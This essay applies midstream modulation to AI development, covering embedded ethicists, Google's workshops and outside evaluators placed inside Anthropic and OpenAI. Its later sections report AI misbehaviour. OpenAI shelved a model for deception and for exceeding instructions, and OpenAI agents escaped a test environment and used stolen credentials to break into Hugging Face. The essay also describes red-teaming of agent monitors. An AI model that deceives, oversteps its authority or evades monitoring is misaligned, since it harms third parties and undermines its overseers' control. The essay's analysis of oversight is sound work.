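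This partly answers Stavrianakis. In Basel, the anthropologist was the one who felt uneasy. Had he followed Smolka's advice, he would have told Giovanni that the turn to cosmetics troubled him and asked why it did not trouble Giovanni, instead of just handing him a typed sheet. Giovanni might still have shrugged, but the two would have had a disagreement to discuss. This approach requires giving up neutrality, though. The scholar in the German COVID-19 study avoided expressing preferences, which nobody can do while making their own discomfort part of the conversation.

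The Basel study counts mainly against the neutral way of using the protocol. It would count against midstream modulation itself if every scholar working inside a laboratory had to accept the laboratory's aims, but the biorefinery project suggests that some do not have to. The project's designers changed their target customers after learning what environmental groups thought of biodegradable plastic. Smolka's remedy, however, depends on the researcher's willingness to listen, and it would not have settled the dispute over security at SynBERC.

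### Public decisions and private conversations

The remaining objection is that the wrong people are having the conversation. Viseu quotes Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two architects of the US nanotechnology programme, who in 2001 described social scientists as "professionally trained representatives of the public interest". The two hoped these scholars would increase the benefits of nanotechnology and make "debilitating public controversies" less likely. But the public did not choose these scholars as its representatives, and people sometimes learn from a controversy that there is a choice to make.

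Michiel van Oudheusden has made a similar complaint about responsible innovation. He argues that its supporters want open discussion but pay too little attention to who has the power to set the terms and make the decision. The sociologist Brian Wynne warned that scholars who work this closely with science can become part of "the very structures of power and culture" that they ought to challenge. Schuurbiers quotes this warning and calls it the real challenge for an embedded researcher. Wynne had himself withdrawn from a government programme because, without allies from his own field, he could not change its fixed ideas about innovation.

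Conversations with researchers may do little about the influence of money on their work. The Delft and Tempe students who talked with Schuurbiers readily admitted that private investors limited their academic freedom, and regarded this as the inevitable result of cuts in government funding. The conversations did not change the investors' influence.

Ownership is equally hard to change from within the laboratory. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, argues that the main problem at SynBERC was the commercial structure of synthetic biology rather than a few careless scientists. Sharp traces this structure partly to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which allows American universities to own and license inventions made with federal money. Potential profit influences which projects go ahead and which risks people take. Biologists cannot change the act through laboratory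 decisions such as using a safer microbe.

Giovanni faced the same kind of difficulty. He turned to cosmetics because drug companies saw too little profit in a new antibiotic. Sessions with an anthropologist would not have changed that, but a government can. Since 2022, for example, the National Health Service in England has paid a fixed annual fee for certain new antibiotics, however many doses doctors prescribe, so a company can earn money from a drug that doctors hold in reserve.

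Fisher answered that outsiders had already tried and failed. Stavrianakis reports him telling the scholars in 2009 that nothing was wrong in principle with outside and top-down approaches, "it's just that they were ineffective". This is a fair judgement of the effect of ELSI and citizens' panels on laboratory decisions. It is too strong as a general claim, because the containment rules for recombinant DNA changed everyday work in laboratories across the United States, and the Montreal Protocol led engineers around the world to redesign their products. STIR also owed its existence partly to outsiders, since Fisher's doctoral research began with the question of how to carry out the nanotechnology act, and a federal agency paid for the programme.

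Fisher and colleagues give a better reply in their 2006 paper, where they say that midstream modulation will work best in tandem with ELSI research, upstream engagement and the various kinds of technology assessment. On this account, a citizens' panel and an embedded scholar need each other. Their list of partners is open-ended, but everything they name is a form of study or discussion. None of it can compel an unwilling laboratory or change who owns the results, so the list needs at least a regulator and a legislature.

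With those additions, the democratic objection no longer applies to the idea itself, but only to a government or company that offers conversations in the laboratory as a substitute for a public decision. Critics have not shown that STIR displaced a law or a public debate, and the US Congress asked for citizens' panels and for integration in the same act. Displacement is more likely to happen through competition for a small budget. According to figures that Viseu cites, the US nanotechnology programme spent $182.2 million on education and "social dimensions" between 2006 and 2010, about 2.3 per cent of its total. David Guston, who helped to lead STIR, estimated that most of this went to education and that only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the programme's total spending went to work on nanotechnology's place in society. That share had to fund the embedded scholars and everyone else doing such work.

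## Ethics work inside AI research and product teams

Some AI companies and universities employ people to raise social and ethical questions while their colleagues build a system. Few of them call this midstream modulation, and studies that apply it or STIR to AI by name are very hard to find. The closest method is probably a programme of workshops at Google. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), its organisers called Fisher and colleagues' approach "similar in spirit" to their own. Most of the evidence about AI therefore comes from related methods and from interviews with the staff who try to make them work.

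### Which decisions are midstream

A team building an AI system has to turn a broad aim into something a computer can calculate. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) mentions a medical algorithm that affected millions of patients and showed significant racial bias. It was meant to find the people who most needed extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each person's care. The American health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Choosing what to predict was a midstream decision, and it probably looked purely technical to the people who made it.

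The team also chooses the data and the people who label it, the tests a model must pass, and often a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. An engineer can change a threshold in minutes, but a new objective means retraining the model, and adding a missing group of patients may mean another year of collecting data. The Collingridge dilemma appears inside a single project because the team makes many of its most lasting choices when it knows least about how the system will behave.

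Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. They found that the available tools mostly check a model's outputs. Engineers get much less help with defining the problem, choosing the data or labelling it, the stages where mistakes are hardest to correct.

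Many teams now build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. They can choose its instructions and decide which tests the finished product must pass, but the other company made the midstream decision about what data to train the model on, and the teams often cannot inspect that data.

### Setting an alarm threshold

A made-up example shows how the STIR decision protocol could work on an AI system. A hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 200 show an urgent problem such as a collapsed lung. A model gives each image a score between 0 and 1. A radiologist immediately reads every image that scores above a threshold, and the rest wait in the ordinary queue.

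| Threshold | Urgent cases flagged | Urgent cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 120 | 80 | 294 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 980 |
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 2,940 |

The opportunity is the choice of threshold, which the engineer has to make before the hospital can use the model. At first the engineer considers only accuracy, the share of images the model gets right. Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.7, at 96.3 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent at 0.5 and 70.5 per cent at 0.3. A model that never raised an alarm would be 98 per cent accurate, because only 2 per cent of the images are urgent. Missing a collapsed lung lowers accuracy by the same amount as wasting a glance on a false alarm. Relying on accuracy is therefore a case of de facto modulation, in which the engineer makes a value judgement without noticing.

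When the scholar asks what else matters, the engineer might mention the patients and the radiologists' time. The two can then work out what each threshold implies. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 finds 40 more urgent cases and causes 686 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra case. Moving on to 0.3 finds another 30 cases, with about 65 more false alarms for each. A team that settles on 0.5 is therefore treating a missed case as at least 17 times as bad as a false alarm, but no more than 65 times as bad. The protocol can make this ratio explicit, but it cannot determine what the ratio should be. Radiologists and patients have a better claim than the engineer to decide that.

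Engineers often want to be given a numerical threshold. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed a staff member who recommended software for checking whether a model works equally well for different groups. The engineers responded, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer or legal standard.

Totals can also hide which patients the errors affect. Suppose that 50 of the 200 urgent cases are women over 70, and that at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags 34 of them and 126 of the other 150. Older women make up a quarter of the urgent cases but 40 per cent of the missed ones. The engineer could lower the threshold for older women, which takes minutes but causes more false alarms in that group. The engineer could instead collect more images of older women and retrain the model, which might take months.

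The list of alternatives may also grow, as it did with the Colorado researcher's new catalyst. In a later session, the engineer might think of using two thresholds. The radiologist would read images above 0.7 immediately, and the radiographer who took the X-ray would glance at those between 0.3 and 0.7 before the patient left. This middle group has 2,716 images, including 70 of the 80 urgent cases that the 0.7 threshold misses. At a minute per image, the extra work comes to about 45 hours a year.

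The hospital may still refuse to pay for the radiographer's time. In that case the engineer has become more aware and deliberated well, but the system hasn't changed. The protocol also doesn't require the engineer to ask whether the hospital would do better to hire another radiologist.

### Ethicists in medical AI projects

McLennan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed making an ethicist a regular member of the team that develops a medical AI system. The ethicist would take part from planning through to testing and use, analyse problems as they arose and offer the developers several defensible ways to deal with them. The team would meet with the ethicist regularly, because a team that consults an ethicist only about problems it has noticed will overlook others. McLennan and colleagues cite the precedent of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years inside Harvard's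 Wyss Institute, attending laboratory meetings and helping to draft research protocols.

An embedded ethicist gives more advice than a STIR scholar. Yet McLennan and colleagues say their approach "eschews efforts at governing technological development", because they think open discussion depends on this. Fisher and colleagues had used the phrase "governance from within" for something very similar. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects who makes decisions. McLennan and colleagues would let the lead developer keep the final say, and they warn that expensive health projects involve large differences in power. They advise teams to agree at the start on who makes decisions and how to handle disputes between ethicists and developers.

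*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the results, describing seven health projects since 2019. The clearest effect on a system came in METHAD, a project in which two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist built a program to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. The team looked for relevant facts that the program might leave out, and made sure that it weighed a patient's likely quality of life after treatment as well as any gain in life expectancy. METHAD was a favourable case, because the program's whole subject was ethics and the ethicist was one of the four people building it.

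In another project, embedded researchers and computer scientists tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between men and women was wider among older patients than younger ones, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. Comparing only men with women, or only older with younger patients, could have missed how badly the models performed for older women. Willem and colleagues don't report a corrected model, so the project is evidence of better testing but not yet of a fairer system.

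In other cases, teams changed how they documented or planned their work. After workshops with the developers of a skin-diagnosis model, the team published a "model card", a short statement of what a model is for and where it may fail. Researchers studying brain implants recognised that clinical trials needed exit plans, because somebody has to maintain an implant after the trial ends. Nursing students who discussed care robots suggested ways of using them that the engineers had not considered.

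Willem and colleagues were describing their own work, and they did not measure outcomes or compare these projects with similar ones without an ethicist. They recommend at least one full-time post throughout a project, which they acknowledge many projects cannot afford.

In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, ethicists in a cancer-care project raise a different worry, that someone who works so close to the research may never address more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. A lighter method also may not turn reflection into action. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, developers imagined being patients affected by their own tools in group design exercises. They became more aware of the people their decisions would affect, but the study suggests only that this could lead them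 to reconsider a design.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University ethics boards in the United States protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, so a project that trains a model on existing data often needs no review. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe how Stanford University tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review. A large AI institute at the university agreed to withhold research grants until applicants completed the review.

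Applicants write a statement of a page or more about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also say how they will reduce those risks and how their research design reflects those measures. The organisers added the second requirement because early applicants had named risks and then argued that the risks were unlikely. At least two academics from different fields read each statement. The panel can ask for changes or a meeting, or recommend that the institute refuse funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

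The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every one. One of the large projects was a plan for AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The problem was the choice of objective, which the team could still change easily because it had not built anything. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity and to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room.

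Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the smaller projects. Of those who answered, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research, including 67 per cent of those the panel had asked to revise. These numbers are high for such a light procedure, but the effects reported in interviews were more modest. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed named a specific change they had made, which two described as significant. One engineer's group was considering making privacy the main research question of a project on sensors in buildings. Of the other 12 researchers, six expected effects later, five saw none, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

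The survey therefore provides better evidence of awareness and plans than of finished systems. Nobody from 12 of the 35 smaller projects replied, and there was no earlier survey of the researchers' views for comparison. A few researchers had applied to the programme partly because it included the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics.

Like the stage gate for the SPICE balloon, the review is a form of direct steering. It has the advantage of reaching people who would not volunteer. Almost none of the researchers interviewed had been through a structured ethics review of this kind before. Everyone surveyed was willing to repeat the review, but 37 per cent of those whom the panel had not asked to revise would repeat it only if they had to. A drawback is that most of the contact comes before the research starts. Grant holders report on their commitments once a year, but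 no panel member is present when an engineer changes the tutor's objective in March.

Few funders ask such questions. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders usually ask applicants about public benefits, which gives them little incentive to mention harms. Some AI conferences check submitted papers for ethical problems, but by then the research is largely finished. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected a paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others on conditions. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies of ethics review at conferences did not examine whether it shapes the research.

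### Moral imagination workshops at Google

Google's workshops are closer to midstream modulation, because they take place during development and the organisers have no power over the team. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google ran more than 70 workshops between 2019 and 2025, for about 1,000 participants. All the authors worked for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, during at least part of the research.

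A team volunteers, usually at the suggestion of its leader or another member. The facilitators find out what the team is building and write a story set five or ten years in the future, when the technology has begun to cause problems. The workshop lasts a day or two. Participants play people affected by the technology, such as users, regulators or someone trying to misuse it, and then discuss which values are at stake and what the team is responsible for. Finally, they write "responsibility objectives" that can go into the team's ordinary planning documents, next to its targets for speed or sales.

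Lange and colleagues compare the method with STIR's decision protocol, since both use structured questions to bring out unstated reasoning. They think placing a scholar in a team for weeks may be impractical in a company. Unlike the protocol, the workshops directly invite engineers to ask whether they are solving the right problem and whether to drop some aims altogether. Schuurbiers had to work towards such second-order questions over many weeks.

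In one workshop, a product team found the planned exercises irrelevant and compared them to a checklist. The facilitators stopped and asked which technical problem worried the team most. This brought out a conflict the team had been avoiding, between fairness and the demands of scaling the product. The team then committed to new objectives for the next development cycle. In another workshop, a senior manager used the ethical discussion to justify decisions he had already made, while junior engineers kept quiet. The facilitators had everyone write down their views before speaking, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging him.

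These are good signs of awareness and deliberation, though the facilitators were the ones who judged them. There is less evidence of later effects. Lange and colleagues say that teams kept paying attention to the issues when their objectives went into planning documents, while workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect. But nobody systematically checked whether teams carried out their objectives. One team shelved its objectives when a company reorganisation changed the project, although an internal website it had made kept the discussion going. Their account gives no example of a product that changed because of a workshop.

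The 2023 account announced research to measure how well the workshops change a team's culture. The 2026 paper reports no formal evaluation of outcomes and presents its conclusions as hypotheses. Its main result is a list of 24 ways a workshop can go wrong, such as a facilitator making a technical mistake or engineers answering "that's a policy decision". The list is unusually frank about failure and should be useful to anyone planning similar workshops, but it comes entirely from teams that chose to take part.

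The method's most serious limit is probably that people choose whether and when to take part. Google has well over 100,000 employees, and the workshops have reached a small fraction of them. Teams close to a major launch tended to postpone taking part, even though their decisions were about to become hard to reverse. Lange and colleagues concede that no workshop can settle a conflict between commercial pressure and social values.

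### What responsible-AI staff report

Ali and colleagues studied how people try to get a recommendation into a product after the discussion. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample is therefore small and may not be typical. It is hard to say in which direction it is biased, because people with bad experiences had more to tell but also more to fear from speaking.

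Most of the staff found engineers friendly and willing to help, but had little authority of their own. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set launch dates. Staff described good results when a team consulted them at the idea stage. More often, teams consulted them after training the model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. Someone might then tell the staff there was no time.

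Companies rewarded teams for increasing revenue or the number of users, but the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. One intern's job was to find evidence that slowing down certain uses of a platform would save the company more than it cost, which was nearly impossible to prove in advance. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships the staff depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

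Some adapted by talking about quality. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This works when a fairer product is also a better one by the company's measures, but several interviewees described cases where the right choice was not to use AI for a feature.

Objecting could be risky. An interviewee called Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would have to report a serious problem and would have no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised backgrounds felt these pressures most. A visiting STIR scholar faces less of this risk than a permanent employee, who could damage their career by objecting, but the employee knows the product better and stays longer.

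The latest of these interviews are from 2022 and 2023, and some things have improved since. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2019 to 2022 often described engineers who had never thought of fairness as part of their work, whereas later studies describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and internal rules. In one of the studies they reviewed, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

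The lack of support has persisted, however. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that practitioners lacked the necessary knowledge. Some practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked the results that made the model look fair. An engineer who does this can know about a problem and use the approved tool without making the system any fairer.

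Methods that rely on willing participants also miss many of the people who make the decisions. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that most research has focused on committed "champions". It is unclear whether what helps them would also work for colleagues who meet these issues in their jobs but don't want to lead on them. Regulation may reach some of these colleagues. Deng and colleagues found that staff often won support by citing current or expected laws, including the EU AI Act. But the same review describes documentation that had become just a compliance exercise, so the law may get ethicists included in meetings without getting their advice taken seriously.

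Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. A randomised trial should be easier to run in AI than in a chemistry laboratory, because software teams can save old versions of a model. A company could test earlier and later models from teams with and without an ethicist on the same data. For the hospital's model, this would show how many urgent cases each version missed and how many of those patients were older women. Finding out whether tired radiologists had started ignoring the alarms would still require a visit to the hospital.

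## Influence from within at the leading AI companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes an argument much like the one for midstream modulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. People should therefore ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Two of his examples, how carefully a company trains a model and how well its engineers can look inside it, are midstream matters.

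A change of practice at one of the few leading AI companies could have large effects. But an insider seeking one has to know what the company is doing, and someone with power over the work has to act on what the insider reports. The insider also needs to be able to object without losing their job, and the company has to accept the disadvantage of changing while its rivals do not.

### Evaluators inside the building

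In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read this material and publish conclusions about it.

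According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

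Earlier reviews depended more on what the company chose to share. When METR reviewed Anthropic's summer 2025 risk report, Anthropic supplied some internal documents, answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees. An outsider in that position has to know what to ask for, while someone with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody thought to mention.

OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table compares the terms.

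| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove material in categories set in advance, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

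METR's terms at Anthropic look broader. A company that negotiates a separate scope with each assessor can exclude an awkward subject from the agreement, which avoids having to redact findings about it later. But OpenAI's assessors use different methods, so one may notice what another misses, and METR now has insight into both companies.

METR used this kind of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how far AI itself was responsible. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March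 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Growth in Anthropic's main index of test scores gave a figure of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

METR published these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to speed up its competitors. That motive is reasonable, but a company could cite it to hide almost anything about how it trains a model. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. This helps readers by telling them that they cannot check the conclusions themselves, but they still have to trust METR.

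The access did reveal one discrepancy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Neither phrase is false, but a government deciding whether to act might read them differently.

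The blogger SE Gyges had already dismissed the arrangement when Amodei first promised it in September. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR holds. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR staff.

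The point about numbers is hard to dispute. Anthropic had about 5,570 employees on LinkedIn in July, or roughly 930 for each of METR's six. The charge of dependence is weaker in one respect, because METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, whereas Viseu was on the payroll of the laboratory she studied. METR also reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its frankness about the redactions is also some evidence of independence, but Anthropic could still end the access tomorrow, as Gyges points out. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right of entry would address much of the objection.

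### Inspecting and modulating

An embedded evaluator does a different job from an embedded scholar. Under Amodei's September proposal, which Gyges quotes, evaluators would verify companies' compliance with their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Training is midstream, so these evaluators can look at decisions while engineers can still change them. But verifying a commitment means comparing the work with a standard already chosen, whereas the STIR scholar asks an engineer what other considerations could matter and what else the engineer could do.

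METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, about as long as a STIR visit, and held fifteen interviews. In a similar period at DSM, Flipse held fifty sessions with only five researchers and returned to their decisions week after week. METR needed information about the whole company, so interviewing a few well-placed people made sense, but the interviews gave no single engineer much occasion to reconsider a choice.

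An inspection can still lead to modulation if somebody changes the work in response. METR's tests of the companies' monitoring systems come closest to this. Anthropic and OpenAI use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and monitor them for misbehaviour with other software. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. An engineer who learns of a way past the monitor has a specific problem to fix and usually more than one way to fix it. Schuurbiers gave a group of biologists similar feedback when he described how they were using their gloves.

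In other cases, the visible change was to a document. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A more accurate risk report helps the public and may make managers more careful, but engineers can still train the next model as before.

Evaluators who concentrate on checking claims will also tend not to question the company's purposes. METR could tell Anthropic that it was speeding up more than its public statement implied, but the assessment did not cover whether Anthropic should be speeding up at all. Similarly, the discussions of safety at the Colorado nanomaterials company did not cover who would benefit from a technology.

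### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that internal tests had found what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception, and that the model had gone beyond what testers asked without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement over its existing model, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), where these faults made the model least trustworthy.

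This is probably the clearest public case of safety staff affecting a major commercial decision at a leading AI company. The responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often heard that there was no time for their concerns once a launch date was set, but in this case OpenAI gave up a launch date it had already set.

Several things made that decision easier. Safety staff had test results and a standard to compare them with, so they did not have to persuade a product manager to accept a delay over a vague worry. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers already had a new model. And in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A second incident, involving a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions, would have been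 very hard to defend. Managers could have made the same decision even if they cared only about the company's reputation and not about the public.

Declining to release a finished model is a veto, like the detergent manufacturer's decision not to sell, and is not in itself modulation. It would become part of modulation if the engineers then changed how they trained the next model because of the test results. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* it attributes slower releases to stricter safety requirements. This suggests that the requirements have some effect. Establishing that the tests led to modulation would require knowing what the engineers did differently between the two models, such as rewarding a model for stopping to ask when its instructions don't cover a situation.

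A company that cancels a model's release may still use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a guide to governing such use, warns that companies may give their most advanced systems privileged access and apply them to valuable work, including AI research, and that loss of control is one possible result. A deceptive model could do considerable harm inside the company without reaching a customer. Jain seemed to accept this, saying that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal use as well as after release. Midstream modulation should have an advantage here, because a rule triggered by a product launch comes too late for a system already in use in the laboratory.

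### Three dismissals

Three days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was.

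The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. As Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

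Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. The two accounts may be compatible, because a company can have a sincere rule about confidential information, and an employee whose job is to explain things to outsiders is more likely than most to break it. The later agreement with METR counts against the simplest version of the researchers' case, since a company that wanted to keep METR away is unlikely to have given it an embedded role within a few weeks.

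The effect on other employees depends less on who was right. The three dismissed employees wrote that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. Nobody has measured this, but a safety engineer at OpenAI now has an obvious reason to tell an assessor less. Embedded evaluation needs employees who will tell assessors where to look, so the loss of candor could be serious even if every document remains available.

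Engineers at an AI company may fear how their employer will react to their talking with a visitor, even if the visitor has no power over them. Companies could reduce that fear with a written list of what staff may tell an evaluator and a promise not to punish honest mistakes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. It doesn't cover disclosures to a private nonprofit such as METR, so an employee who confides in METR's staff has to rely mainly on the company's goodwill.

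### Pausing alone and pausing together

Even if an insider has access, persuasive evidence and a secure job, the company may refuse to slow down because other companies will not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be at the forefront of research, including safety research.

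The earlier calculation with ten laboratories supports this reasoning, though less strongly when only three companies are clearly in the lead. Each of the three can also reason this way, and if they all do, none will pause, even though all might prefer that everyone pause.

In a statement published in November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The statement's organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

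The old commitment also helped engineers raise concerns, which neither side's main argument covers. An engineer who thought the safety measures were inadequate could point to a published promise, as a European engineer will be able to point to the legal duty to reduce risk. After February, an engineer who relied on that promise has to win the argument about competition first.

Anthropic's leaders now favour going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei offered embedded evaluators as a step that Anthropic would take alone. Hosting six visitors is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so the offer does not show what the company would give up on its own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more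 dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit Anthropic.

Many employees have asked for outside help. In late July, soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public, 1,224 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. The signers included Amodei, Jain and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both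 companies endorsed the letter.

By one early count, the letter's signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They were a small, self-selected minority that included an unusual number of senior people. If even a chief executive and a chief scientist think they cannot slow their own companies, a doctoral-level engineer with a decision protocol is unlikely to manage it. The letter is therefore strong evidence from insiders that influence from within needs direct steering alongside it.

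On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, it is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, raised to the power of −1/*N*. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives them one in eight has a perplexity of 8. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) A shared limit could forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity until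 they had the safeguards.

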